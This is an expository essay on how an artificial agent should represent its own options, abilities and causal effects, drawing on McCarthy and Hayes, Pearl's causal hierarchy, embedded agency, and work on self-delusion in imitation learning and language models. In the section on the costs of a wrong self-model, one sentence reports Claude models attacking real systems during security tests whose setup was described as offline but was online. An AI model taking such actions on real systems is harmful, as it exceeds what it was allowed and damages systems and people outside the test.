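# How an artificial agent should model its own causal influence and control

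## What a self-model has to represent

A self-model is the part of an agent's knowledge that represents its own options, the choices it is likely to make and the effects of those choices. In AI research and decision theory, an agent is any system that takes in information about its surroundings and selects actions in pursuit of a goal. People, chess programs and robots are all agents. A chess program needs only a simple self-model, because it needs to know little about itself beyond which pieces it may move. A machine working in a building or on the internet needs a more detailed one, because it causes some of the events there.

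Philosophers have argued about this subject for centuries under the name of free will. It became an engineering problem when the computer scientists McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, listed questions that an intelligent program should be able to answer from its model of the world. Two separate questions on the list were what will happen next and what will happen if the program takes a certain action.

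### The corridor robot

Take a robot that has to carry a parcel from a mailroom to an office. Two corridors lead there. On busy days a cleaning cart stands in the left corridor, and people slow the robot down in the right one. The travel times, in seconds, are these:

| | Left corridor | Right corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet day, no cart | 40 | 50 |
| Busy day, cart | 90 | 70 |

A camera at the junction shows whether the cart is there. The robot's program looks up the two times for that kind of day, compares them and turns the robot toward the lower one. Today is quiet, so the robot turns left.

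Nothing here is random. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* defines determinism as holding if the way things are at one time, together with natural law, fixes everything that follows. The robot needs only a small version of this, in which the same program with the same inputs always produces the same turn. Its policy, the rule that maps what it has observed to what it does, is "right if there is a cart, otherwise left". Its world model is whatever it uses to predict how its surroundings change, with or without its actions. Here that is little more than the table. According to the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, under *Representing States, Actions, and Goals*, an agent that reasons about what to do needs goals, a model of the world and a model of what its actions lead to. The robot has crude forms of all three.

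Four questions about the robot sound alike and need separate answers:

1. What will I do? (Turn left.)
2. What would happen if I did each thing? (Left, 40 seconds. Right, 50.)
3. What can I bring about? (Delivery within 45 seconds, yes. Within 30, no.)
4. Which past events were my doing? (The parcel's arrival, yes. The empty corridor, no.)

### Why one answer does not supply the others

Suppose an engineer uses the program listing and the camera feed to forecast the robot's every turn without error. Suppose also that there are two such buildings, identical except that workers have removed the floor at the far end of the right corridor in one of them, and nobody has updated the robot's table. On a quiet day, the robot turns left in both buildings and arrives after 40 seconds, as the engineer forecast. A right turn would have delivered the parcel in one building and wrecked the robot in the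 other, but the forecast doesn't include this difference.

*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) formalizes such cases as deterministic models that agree on the whole history but disagree about what an outside change would do. Such cases are common. In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (2020), Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues use three layers of question that the computer scientist Judea Pearl named seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing covers what one observation reveals about another. Doing covers what would happen if someone imposed an action. Imagining covers what would have happened otherwise, given what did happen. They proved that for almost every causal model, the facts at a lower layer do not determine the answers at a higher one. ("Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution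 has probability zero of being an exception.) More data of the same sort will therefore not answer those higher-layer questions, but even partial knowledge of the mechanism can. This is why the engineer would do better to walk down the right corridor than to collect another thousand forecasts.

Knowing the outcome of each action is also not enough to predict which action an agent will take. We can predict which way the robot will turn from its table of travel times only if we also know that it prefers the shorter time. A robot built to spare its wheels might have the same table and go right every day.

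In AIList Digest's *Still More Free Will* (1988), Drew McDermott described a robot that predicts its own action instead of choosing it. The robot is standing next to a bomb. It knows all about bombs and has plenty of time to get away, so it infers that it will save itself, concludes that it need do nothing, and stays where it is. The same inference would be fine if it were about another robot, but here it fails because the forecast depended on a decision that the robot never made.

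Ability differs from both prediction and the effects of particular actions. McCarthy (2000) summed up the first difference in the sentence "I can, but I won't". The corridor robot can take the right corridor today, but it won't. The second difference is easier to miss. If the office door had a four-digit lock, the robot could press any four keys, and entering the right code would open the door. But the robot doesn't know the code, so a plan can't rely on it to open the door. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) calls this the difference between simple and intentional ability. Someone who rolls a six with a fair die was able to roll it, but had no control over the result.

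The same article separates general from specific ability. A trained tennis player who is miles from any court and has no racket still has the general ability to serve, but she doesn't have the option of serving. A robot deciding what to do should consider its specific abilities, since working wheels won't get it through a locked fire door. McCarthy and Hayes gave "can" a formal definition that suits deterministic machines and doesn't depend on what the machine will actually do.

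To learn from its mistakes, an agent needs to know what it caused. McCarthy and Hayes wanted their program to form sentences such as "had I done thus-and-so I would have been successful" and to change its procedures accordingly. By their test, a part of the system caused a condition if changing that part's output would have prevented the condition. Lawyers call this the but-for test, and it gives the wrong answer whenever a backup would have produced the same result. *Causality Without Causal Models* (Halpern and Pass, 2025) uses an example from the philosopher David Lewis, in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first and shatters it. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered it, so by the but-for test Suzy did not break the bottle. The corridor robot is in Suzy's position if a second robot with a duplicate parcel is 20 seconds behind it.

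Halpern and Pass build on a repair that repeats the counterfactual test while holding some actual fact fixed. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw was a cause. The same method does not show that Billy's throw was a cause, because we would have to hold fixed that Suzy's rock missed, when it actually hit.

So whether an agent brought about an outcome depends on the details of what happened as well as on what each action would have led to. In *Prototypical Applications*, another part of the textbook on computational agents, a delivery robot's inputs include the experience of someone forcibly moving it. If someone shoves the robot into the right corridor, it ends up in the right place but did not get there by its own action. Experiments do not settle such questions in general either. Bareinboim and colleagues use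 the example of an invented drug to ask what share of the patients who went untreated and died would have lived with treatment. They can compute the answer, about 2%, only because they wrote down the complete causal model, since no trial can go back and treat patients who have already died.

### Agents outside and inside their world

Much of the theory of rational choice makes these questions look easier than they are, because it places the agent outside the world it acts on. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, call such agents dualistic. Their example is Alexei, who is playing a video game. The game is a function that takes button presses and returns pictures. Alexei can work out what any sequence of presses would produce without having to think about himself, because he is not in the game.

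The best-known mathematical example is AIXI, an idealized learner that considers every computable environment, gives more weight to the simpler ones and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call it a Cartesian dualist, since nothing that happens in its environment can overwrite its policy. (Hutter invented AIXI, so this is not a hostile description.)

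Real agents are like Demski and Garrabrant's other character, Emmy, who is part of the environment she is trying to improve. An embedded agent like Emmy has no well-defined input and output channels. It is smaller than its environment, so it cannot hold a full model of it. It can reason about and change itself, and it is made of the same stuff as its environment.

The corridor robot's table is dualist. It gives a time for each corridor and kind of day, but it leaves out the robot itself, which is a physical part of the environment. While the robot computes at a junction, it blocks the way and drains its battery, and another robot running the same program may be approaching from the other side. This second robot is a problem even for the idealized theory. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that an environment containing a second AIXI falls outside the class of environments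 that the first one considers, so the guarantees that rest on that class no longer apply.

### The action the robot does not take

Given its program and a picture of an empty corridor, the robot turns left, so the statement "the robot turns right" contradicts those facts. But the program turns left because 40 is less than 50, and the 50 describes a right turn that cannot occur given those facts. Every agent that chooses by comparing actions has this problem, because only one of the actions it ranks is consistent with its own program and inputs. For McCarthy and Hayes, an intelligent program has to be designed to prove, using an exact sense of "can", that the other actions are open to it "without denying that it is a deterministic machine".

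A robot that is certain it will turn left can't use the obvious tools, conditional probability and ordinary logic, to work out what would happen if it turned right. The probability of arriving on time given a right turn is the probability of both happening divided by the probability of a right turn, which for this robot is 0/0, as Demski and Garrabrant point out. In ordinary logic, an "if" statement with a false first half is true whatever its second half is, so "if the robot turns right, it arrives in 50 seconds" and "if the robot turns right, it explodes" are both true.

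The robot needs a counterfactual, a statement of what would happen if something were different. It is hard to say what else would then differ, and a causal graph helps with this. A causal graph is a diagram with a node for each variable and an arrow from one variable to another wherever changing the first, with the rest held fixed, can change the second. In the robot's graph, one arrow runs directly from the cart to the arrival time, and a chain of arrows runs from the cart to the camera image, from the image to the turn, and from the turn to the arrival time. For the robot to turn right, something in that chain has to change, and the answer depends on what changes.

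How long the robot would have taken if it had turned right depends on what else would have been different. If there had been a cart, it would have been a busy day, and the right corridor would have taken 70 seconds. If the program had been different, every robot in the building with the same program would also have turned right, and they might all have got stuck. If something had set the wheels to the right at the last moment, without changing the cart, the camera or the program, the trip would have taken 50 seconds, the number in the table. Researchers call this last kind of change an intervention, and it is the usual reading of "if the robot had turned right". It requires reasoning about a break in the robot's workings that is not going to occur, and it leaves out by design whatever the robot's choice shares with its copies.

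One common reply is that the robot does not yet know what it will do. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) makes this point about an optimal decision procedure, which must be deterministic and must still consider alternatives. McCarthy and Hayes also relied on it. The reply explains why the robot may keep both turns on its list, but not which number to put next to the right turn. McDermott did not accept even the explanation for keeping both turns. He imagined a robot whose life is so routine that it often has its own program listing and all the coming sensor data. It can simulate its decision beforehand in as much detail as it likes, but it still has to decide when the moment comes.

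*Simple Deterministic Free Will* (McCarthy, 2002) is more constructive. It proposes that a deterministic mechanism can use a non-deterministic theory, purely as a computing device, to generate the choices that it then ranks. On this view, the alternatives belong to the theory the program reasons with and need not exist in the machine's physics. This seems right and meets the 1969 demand in outline, but it leaves open which theory the program should use.

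### What a wrong self-model costs

An agent that overestimates its control makes plans it cannot carry out. If the robot treats the cart as something it controls, it will promise delivery within 45 seconds every day and be late on every busy day.

An agent can also overlook some of its own effects. For example, a robot may hold up everyone at a junction while it works out the fastest route. In 2026, Anthropic's Claude models attacked real systems during security tests because the test setup described a simulation without internet access but was actually online, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

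The least obvious mistake is to read one's own acts as evidence about the world. Suppose half of all days are busy, and the robot logs each turn and travel time but not the cart. Its left turns average 40 seconds and its right turns 70. If the robot took those averages for the effects of turning, it would turn left every day, and its average trip would lengthen from 55 seconds to 65. The log is accurate, but it shows slow right turns because the robot turns right on slow days. The same problem arises with the drug in Bareinboim and colleagues' example. Of the patients who take it, 74% survive, largely because doctors give it to patients who already have a natural resistance. Giving it to everybody would leave 25% alive, compared with 40% if nobody took it.

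Wyeth and Hutter's analysis suggests that an agent can fall into this error by modelling itself more truthfully, as one more part of the world. They studied a variant of AIXI that explains its own actions with the same hypotheses it uses for its observations, which is the most direct way to turn a dualistic agent into an embedded one. Before this agent predicts what an action will lead to, it shifts weight toward the hypotheses under which it was likely to take that action. In the corridor, it would therefore think the cart more probable merely because it was considering a right turn.

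## What a deterministic machine can do

On a quiet day the corridor robot will turn left, but it can turn right. McCarthy and Hayes defined "can" exactly, in a way that makes both claims true of a deterministic machine. They model the world as a system of automata, simple machines that each have a state and update it at each time step by a fixed rule, taking account of signals from the others. To find out what an automaton p can do in a situation s, we replace p's outgoing signals with inputs that we can set freely, and leave everything else unchanged. If some sequence of inputs would eventually make a condition π true, then p can bring about π, written can(p, π, s).

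For the robot, the cut goes between the program and the wheels. If someone types "right", the parcel arrives after 50 seconds, so the robot can deliver it by the right corridor. The program listing doesn't contradict this, because nothing the program computes reaches the wheels any more. (This is an intervention, which Pearl later wrote as do(a).)

### Three automata

McCarthy and Hayes work through a system of three automata, all of which start in state 0:

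- Automaton 1 adds 1 to its state at each tick. It sends automaton 2 the signal 2 while its own state is 0, and the signal 1 from then on.
- Automaton 2 adds to its state the signal from automaton 1 plus twice the signal from automaton 3.
- Automaton 3 stays at 0 if it is at 0, and otherwise counts upward. It sends automaton 2 the signal 0 from state 0 and the signal 1 from any other state.

Left alone, the system runs like this:

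| Time | State of 1 | State of 2 | State of 3 | Signal from 1 | Signal from 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Automaton 2 goes from 0 to 0 + 2 + (2 × 0) = 2 and keeps increasing, so it is never in state 1. If we cut the line from automaton 1 and type a 1 at time 0 instead, automaton 2 goes to 0 + 1 + (2 × 0) = 1. Automaton 1 can therefore put automaton 2 in state 1, although it never does.

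Next, we restore that line and cut the one from automaton 3. If we type x in place of its signal, automaton 2 goes to state 0 + 2 + 2x, which is 2 or 4, and no later signal can lower it. Automaton 3 therefore cannot put automaton 2 in state 1. (McCarthy (2000) reworks the example and at this point mistakenly gives automaton 2's state at time 1 as 1, instead of the 2 that follows from its equations.) A forecast would treat automata 1 and 3 alike, because neither ever puts automaton 2 in state 1, although automaton 1 could have.

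Automaton 1's internal rule does not affect whether it can put automaton 2 in state 1. It could still do so even if the rule made it send a 7 at every tick. Ability in this sense depends on a position in the system, so anything in that position has it. McCarthy and Hayes admit that this is counter-intuitive. It is very different from what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls narrow abilities, which any two agents share if they are the same inside.

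### Signals from outside

If signals also enter the system from outside, McCarthy and Hayes offer two definitions of "can". Under the stricter one, p can bring about π if a single fixed sequence of outputs would bring it about whatever the outside signals are. The looser one lets p's outputs depend on what p receives, so p can bring about π if there is an automaton that, put in p's place, would bring it about whatever the outside signals are. In 1969 they did not know which definition was preferable, and by 2000 McCarthy expected both to be useful.

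Suppose the cleaning cart is an outside signal. The robot can deliver within 70 seconds even in the strict sense, because the right corridor never takes longer than that. It cannot take the faster corridor in the strict sense, because the faster one is the left on quiet days and the right on busy days. It can in the looser sense, because it has the camera.

The same approach applies to the four-digit lock. If the code is a fixed part of the world, some sequence of four key presses opens the door, so the robot can open the door. But if the code counts as an outside signal, no single sequence of four key presses works for every code. Entering all ten thousand codes in turn would work, if the lock allows that many attempts. A planning agent would do well to treat whatever it doesn't know as an outside signal.

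### Where to cut

A person is a chain of parts, and what he can do changes with the link that we cut. McCarthy and Hayes tried three places:

| Place of the cut | Jump over a building | Ride a unicycle untrained | Dial the President's secret number |
|---|---|---|---|
| The joints | Can | Can | Can |
| The nerves leading to the muscles | Cannot | Can | Can |
| An "organ of will" | Cannot | Cannot | Cannot |

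Some motion of a man's joints would carry him over a building, even if his muscles are too weak to produce it. If we move the cut inward, to where nerve impulses leave the spinal cord, his muscles become part of the fixed surroundings and he can't make the jump. He can still ride a unicycle, because the right nerve signals would keep him on it. For the last row, McCarthy and Hayes suppose an organ of will that makes decisions and passes them to the rest of the brain, which holds his knowledge and tries to carry them out. A decision to dial the President's number now fails because the rest of the brain doesn't have the number, but a decision to dial those particular digits would succeed. His lack of skill on a unicycle is also outside the organ, so he can't ride one. McCarthy later remarked that the organ presumably won't match any specific part of the brain.

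In linguistics, Santorio's *Ability Modals as Causal Modals* similarly proposes that someone is able to do a thing only if some state of hers, such as an intention, is enough to produce it in the circumstances. His example is Clem, who always hits the dartboard but can't control where. She is able to hit the top or bottom half, but she isn't able to hit the top half in particular, or the bottom half in particular. This makes no sense if the cut is at her joints, since some movement of her arm would hit the top half. It makes sense if the cut is at her intention, because her intention gets the dart to the board and luck determines which half it hits.

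The earlier statement that the corridor robot cannot deliver within 30 seconds assumed a cut behind the motors. If we cut at the axles instead, some rotation of the wheels would deliver the parcel in ten seconds. McCarthy and Hayes thought that each of these senses of "can" had its uses and that nobody should look for a single best one. A program choosing its next command, however, should cut where commands leave its decision routine, because the motors will be weak and the door code unknown whatever it decides.

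### The two Martians

All this assumes that the world is already divided into parts. McCarthy and Hayes imagine two Martians watching people in a room. One sees several people. The other treats all the heads as one automaton and all the bodies as another, so no single person has an output to cut. The Martians will disagree about what can do what. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues more generally that nearly all agents have many plausible boundaries, and that in some cases there is an agent under one reasonable choice of causal variables but not under another.

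McCarthy and Hayes reply that a head interacts more closely with its own body than with the other heads, and goes on doing so after the meeting breaks up. They back this with a counting argument. A machine with k states and no inputs can be divided in two by writing its states into the cells of a grid with m rows and n columns, where mn is at least k. Each state's row is then the state of one part, and its column is the state of the other. Every way of filling the grid gives such a division, but most are useless because each part needs nearly complete information about the other to update. Few machines have any division in which the parts exchange only a handful of different signals. They argue that a machine with one such division would therefore very rarely have a second that differs by more than the names of the states. They conclude that our own division of the world into people and things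 almost certainly has a unique and objective status.

The smallest case is easy to count, although they called the count "not worth working out in detail". A machine with four states has 4⁴ = 256 possible update rules. Its states can be arranged in a two-by-two grid in three ways, not counting those that differ only in names. For each arrangement, 16 rules let the two parts run without exchanging signals. Some rules work for more than one arrangement, so the total is 32, of which 24 work for exactly one arrangement and 8 work for all three.

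In this tiny case, then, clean splits are uncommon and usually unique, as McCarthy and Hayes expected. But their inference is weaker than it looks, because it moves from "few machines have one good division" to "very few have two" as if having one made no difference to the chance of having another. Here, a rule picked at random has a 1 in 16 chance of splitting along a given grid, while a rule that already splits along one grid has a 1 in 2 chance of splitting along any other. The eight rules that split along more than one grid are very regular, such as the one under which nothing ever changes.

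The overlap presumably shrinks as machines get bigger, and physics offers some support. *Locality from the Spectrum* (2017) shows that almost all Hamiltonians, the mathematical objects that determine how quantum systems change over time, have no division into parts that interact only locally. Where such a division exists, it is generically the only one, which is the pattern McCarthy and Hayes needed. The uniqueness result rests on a proof together with numerical examples from small systems.

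However, regular cases are common in nature. Two identical pendulums joined by a weak spring affect each other, but if the swings are small, the sum and the difference of their positions don't. The standard of least interaction would therefore divide the system into the sum and the difference instead of the two pendulums, although nobody would call a sum or a difference a thing.

This reply works well enough for telling apart people in a room. It doesn't help us decide whether to draw the boundary at the joints, the nerves or the will, because the parts of a person interact heavily everywhere. That choice has to depend on why we are asking. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* calls such commitments arbitrary, which seems too strong, since an answer that depends on the boundary is still definite once we have said where the boundary is and why.

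### Having choices and knowing about them

The three automata have abilities but no knowledge of them. McCarthy (2000) distinguishes what an agent can achieve from what it knows about its options. Someone who reads in a newspaper's chess column that White mates in three knows that White can do it, perhaps without seeing how. A typical chess program has a different limitation, because it scores each move on its list but never considers the list as a whole. A human player notices when a position is cramped, meaning that few moves avoid disaster, and tries to cramp the opponent. McCarthy wanted robots to think about their own situation this way, so that a robot with too few options would arrange to have more next time.

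*Simple Deterministic Free Will*, his later paper, makes the comparison precise. One situation is at least as free as another if a single action in it can achieve anything that a single action could achieve in the other. For example, driving to work instead of cycling keeps open the option of shopping on the way home. People sometimes choose to have fewer options, and McCarthy suggests that they do so partly because they fear their preferences will change.

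The same paper formalizes choice in situation calculus, a logic in which Result(a, s) stands for the situation that follows if action a occurs in situation s. The first stage gives the Result of each available action without specifying which action occurs. The second stage adds a rule that a1 occurs if the actor prefers Result(a1, s) to Result(a2, s), and a2 occurs otherwise. McCarthy's example is greedy John, who prefers more money to less and will have $2 million if he does A1 and $1 million if he does A2. The first stage alone doesn't determine what John does, but adding the rule implies that he does A1.

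The Result that the agent computes is a simplified situation, not a complete state of the world. McCarthy considers working out what kind of thing a Result should be an unsolved part of building human-level AI.

Free will in this sense depends on how a machine works inside. A tic-tac-toe program has it if it compares moves, but not if it looks up the same moves in a table of all positions, although no opponent could tell the difference. The corridor robot has it because it compares two travel times. If an engineer replaced that comparison with a circuit that steers right whenever the camera detects a cart, the robot would turn exactly as before but would no longer be choosing. It still *could* turn right on a quiet day by the 1969 definition, because it would occupy the same place.

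McCarthy suggested an experiment to detect such choosing by observing behavior. An ape moves a lever that knocks a prize off a shelf to the left or the right. Six baffles, with 64 possible settings, then deflect the prize to the ape or to a rival. If the ape practises on 32 settings and then gets the other 32 right, it is probably tracing the consequences, because a memorized table would cover only the settings it had practised.

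Yudkowsky (2008), in *Possibility and Could-ness*, explains the word "could" with a simple planning program. The program searches forward from its starting state and labels as reachable every state it has found a route to, along with any state it can get to from there. If I can drive from San Jose to San Francisco, and from San Francisco to Berkeley, then Berkeley is reachable. The agent's basic actions are labeled reachable from the start, because the search needs somewhere to begin.

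On this account, "I could" is what the label feels like to a creature whose brain runs the search. *Possibility and Could-ness* applies this to a man standing near a cliff who is not suicidal. He could jump, in the sense that his brain's search includes jumping as a basic action, but it is physically impossible that he will, because his brain will never choose it.

The label is the agent's record of an ability, and it may be wrong. A robot with an outdated table will still label the far end of a corridor as reachable after workers have removed the floor. The search may also never list many of the possibilities, a problem the computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised in a comment on the essay. McCarthy and Hayes's definition still covers those possibilities because it ranges over every sequence of signals. The two accounts fit together well if McCarthy and Hayes's defines the ability and Yudkowsky's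 describes how a planner keeps track of it.

### "She could have, had she chosen to"

Another commenter told Yudkowsky that he had arrived at classical compatibilism. Compatibilism is the view that free will can exist even if earlier events determine every later one. Its classical defenders, from Hume onward, relied on what is now called the conditional analysis of ability. Kearl and Wallace, in *Agentive Modals and Agentive Modality*, trace the best-known wording to A. J. Ayer, who held that "I could have acted otherwise" means first of all that I would have acted otherwise if I had so chosen. In the usual modern form, a person is able to do something exactly when she would do it if she tried. Such a statement can be true even if determinism is true, because it concerns only what would follow from a choice.

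This is close to a cut at the organ of will, where we set the choice and see whether the action follows. But McCarthy and Hayes's account does better than the conditional analysis when a good golfer misses an easy putt. She tried and failed, so it is false that she would have holed it if she had tried, and the conditional analysis implies that she couldn't have. McCarthy and Hayes require only that *some* sequence of outputs would work, and slightly different nerve signals would have sunk the ball. *Agentive Modals* (Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan, 2016) revises the conditional analysis in a similar way, so that she can hole the putt if there is some practically available action, such as aiming a little to the left, that would succeed if she tried it.

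The repair brings back the problem of the secret telephone number. In *Week 3*, a seminar handout, Mandelkern (2024) imagines Lucie in front of 100 buttons. Button 77 disarms a bomb and the other 99 set it off, but she doesn't know which is which. She can disarm the bomb if her available actions are "push 1", "push 2" and so on, but she very probably can't if they are "disarm the bomb" and "don't". So the answer depends on how we list her actions, much as it depended on where we cut. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, extend the conditional analysis to machine learning models, for which it is even less obvious what would count as trying.

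### The red candy

Keith Lehrer published the standard counterexample to the conditional analysis in 1968. Someone offers a man a bowl of small red sugar balls. They remind him of drops of blood, and his aversion is so strong that he cannot choose to take one. If he did choose to, he would take one, since nothing is wrong with his arm. The conditional analysis therefore implies that he is able to take one, even though he plainly isn't.

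Moving the cut looks promising, but to get "cannot" in Lehrer's example we would have to cut inside the will and count the aversion as part of the man's surroundings. A cut at the nerves gives "can", because the right nerve signals would move his hand to the bowl. A cut at the output of the will also gives "can", because a typed-in decision would reach a healthy arm. That second cut would correctly give "cannot" if the aversion froze his hand after he had decided, since the aversion would then lie beyond the cut, but Lehrer's aversion interferes with the deciding itself.

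That gives the right verdict, but the method gives no reason to stop there. The corridor robot's preference for shorter trips is also part of its deciding. If we put the preference beyond the cut as well, the robot cannot turn right on a quiet day. McCarthy and Hayes saw that this leads to ever narrower senses of "can", ending in a superfluous one where a person can do only what he actually does. Moving the cut lets us express the right answer about the candy, but we have to find that answer some other way.

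Philosophers who repair the conditional analysis have the same problem. Mandelkern and colleagues can reply that taking a candy isn't practically available to the man, roughly because he couldn't reasonably decide to do it. Kearl and Wallace respond with the case of Mari, who has the same phobia but whose therapist has misled her into believing she doesn't. She could reasonably decide to take a candy, but she still can't take one. They conclude that the newer analyses assume the ability to perform basic actions, which is a large part of what needed explaining.

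They also discuss a proposal from David Lewis's posthumously published notes. On his view, a person is able to do something if some basic action would amount to doing it and there is no obstacle to that action, where an obstacle is something that would prevent it even if things were a little different. This suggests a test we can run on an automaton, which is to reconnect the line we cut and vary the input. The corridor robot turns right as soon as a cart appears. The man near the cliff might jump if there were a fire behind him and water below. Lehrer's man leaves the candy alone whatever anyone offers him. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay similarly proposed asking whether reasons, threats or incentives could have got the person to act differently.

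This test does separate a phobia from a preference, but under it, what an agent can do depends on how the agent responds as well as on its position. Ability also becomes a matter of degree, since a large enough bribe will overcome a mild phobia.

An agent choosing its next action need not rule out an option just because it will probably reject it, since the purpose of choosing is to decide which options to reject. But when it plans later actions, it has to account for what it will refuse to do. If a plan requires it to eat a red candy on Thursday, its aversion to red candy will be an obstacle then, just as a locked door would be, and the plan has to work around it.

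## Why an agent should not treat its own action as evidence

An agent that knows its options must still predict what each one would lead to. The corridor robot would predict wrongly if it relied on its log, where right turns look slow only because the robot makes them on busy days. An agent avoids this mistake by treating its action as an intervention, written do(a). Three variables are enough to show how this works.

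A hidden state Θ affects both the action A and the outcome O, and the action also affects the outcome. For the robot, Θ is the kind of day, A is the turn and O is the travel time. Statisticians call a variable like Θ a confounder.

If we condition on an action a, we treat it like any other event and first revise the probability of each hidden state θ:

P(o | a) = Σ P(o | θ, a) × P(θ | a)

If we intervene, we delete the arrow from Θ to A and set A to a ourselves. The action then reveals nothing about Θ, so each hidden state keeps the probability it had before:

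P(o | do(a)) = Σ P(o | θ, a) × P(θ)

In the log, every left turn happened on a quiet day and every right turn on a busy one, so conditioning on the action gives 40 seconds for left and 70 for right. Intervening averages over both kinds of day. Half of all days are busy, so it gives ½ × 40 + ½ × 90 = 65 seconds for left and ½ × 50 + ½ × 70 = 60 for right. A robot whose camera has broken can't tell which kind of day it is, so it should go right every day, even though left has the shorter average time in its log.

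To choose between actions, the agent gives each outcome y a value V(y) and takes the action with the highest interventionist expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ P(y | do(a)) × V(y), summed over the outcomes y

### The prize and the frog

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) reduces the problem to a game with two boxes. One holds a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert who knows the arrangement always opens the box with the prize. Suppose we record many of the expert's games without noting the arrangement, and train a model to predict the records. Then we let the model play by doing whatever it predicts the expert would do.

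The model can't see the arrangement either, so it gives each box a probability of ½ and picks at random. Say it picks box 1. If it conditions on that pick, it gets

P(prize in box 1 | A = 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

If it treats the pick as an intervention, it gets

P(prize in box 1 | do(A = 1)) = (q × ½) / (q × ½ + q × ½) = ½

where q is the probability that a player who can't see the arrangement picks box 1. Since q is the same for both arrangements, it cancels. The predicted chance of finding the prize is likewise 1 in the first case and ½ in the second. Certainty would be correct if the expert had made the pick. The model made it by chance, and would have been just as certain about box 2.

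The error matters once the agent has a better option than guessing. Suppose the prize scores +1, the frog scores −1, and the agent can look inside a box first for a deduction of 0.2. Looking first then yields 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, while a blind pick yields 0 on average. An agent that treats its pick as an intervention will look first, but one that conditions on its pick as evidence values a blind pick at 1 and so never looks.

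The calculation depends on knowing the direction of causation. If someone put the prize in whichever box the player had chosen, the pick would determine where the prize was, and do(A = 1) would correctly give a probability of 1. If the agent sees the arrangement before it picks, conditioning and intervening give the same answer, because the pick provides no further information about the arrangement.

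### Self-delusion over many rounds

Ortega and colleagues call this error self-delusion. They show that a model that acts must treat its own past actions as interventions and everything that comes from outside as ordinary evidence. The agent can then learn from the effects of its actions, but not from the fact that it took them. The formula for updating on an action and its result therefore omits the factor P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would have taken action a in hidden state θ.

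They illustrate this with a bandit, a row of slot-machine arms that pay out at different rates. One of five arms is the best and pays 75% of the time, and the others pay 25%. A noisy expert who knows the best arm pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The agent imitates the expert without knowing which arm is best, so it starts by giving each arm a 20% chance. From their numbers we can work out how confident it is in an arm after pulling it once:

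| | The arm pays | The arm doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|
| Agent conditions on its pull | 82% | 33% |
| Agent intervenes | 43% | 8% |

An agent that conditions becomes more confident in an arm even when the arm pays nothing, because the pull itself counts for more than the disappointing result. In the runs that Ortega and colleagues print, two of the three conditioning agents settled on a wrong arm. One of them pulled arm 3 in 19 rounds out of 20. All three intervening agents ended up mostly on the best arm. (Under the stated probabilities, no arm should ever have more than a 60% chance of being the next pull, so 19 out of 20 would be extremely rare. Perhaps the expert behind the printed runs was less noisy.)

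Self-delusion occurs only when there is a hidden confounder. It disappears if the agent can see everything the expert saw, and it hardly matters if the observations soon reveal the hidden state. Standard reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, also avoids it, because the agent's actions are inputs to the model instead of events the model predicts. This is an advantage of the dualistic picture. The problem arises when an agent includes its own actions in the same model as everything else, as in the variant of AIXI that Wyeth and Hutter studied.

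This is the usual situation for a language model. It learns from text by people who knew things they didn't write down, then continues text it wrote itself. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". The guess then becomes part of the text the model continues. In the training data, people who named an author usually knew who it was, so the model goes on as if Maxwell were the author.

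### Training the delusion away

Ortega and colleagues propose a training method with two kinds of correction. In factual teaching, which is used for observations, the agent predicts what will happen next and is penalized according to what does happen. In counterfactual teaching, which is used for actions, the agent predicts what the expert would do, draws its own action from that prediction and carries it out. The expert then reveals what they would have done in its place, and the agent is penalized according to how probable it had thought that action was. If the box game had several rounds, an untrained agent would start with box 1 equally often under both arrangements. Its first pick would therefore be no evidence of what the expert recommends next, and the agent would learn to ignore that pick when predicting the recommendation.

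The method needs an expert who knows the hidden state and is available throughout training, so recordings of experts aren't enough. Once the agent does something that the recorded expert didn't, the recording no longer shows what would have happened next. Another recording that begins with the agent's action may come from a different hidden state. More recordings of the same kind would not solve this problem, which Ortega and colleagues left open. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) approaches it by separating the hidden factors that the expert could see from those that the expert couldn't.

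Douglas and colleagues train the model further on its own attempts and their real results, a remedy that needs no expert. They tested it on a padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game, while the correct settings of the other five changed from game to game. The experts in the training data always knew the whole code. A small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, could therefore learn from their games that whenever a player flips one of the five changing switches, that switch is now right, which is false when the model itself is guessing.

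The experiment measured the gap between the model's predictions about whether the lock was open and the true probabilities. Further training on its own games cut this gap from 1.39 to 0.18. The model opened the lock about as often as before (17.1% of the time, up from 16.3%), since it still couldn't see the code, but it estimated more accurately whether it had succeeded.

Douglas and colleagues also describe a related error they call predictor-policy incoherence, in which the agent's action counts as evidence about what kind of player is acting. Their example is a game in which a player picks diamonds or hearts in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, starting with hearts wins half the time, and anything else loses. If the players in the training data pick at random, only a quarter of those who start with diamonds win, so one winner in three started that way. A model that imitates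 the winners will start with diamonds only a third of the time, even though it would win whenever it started with them.

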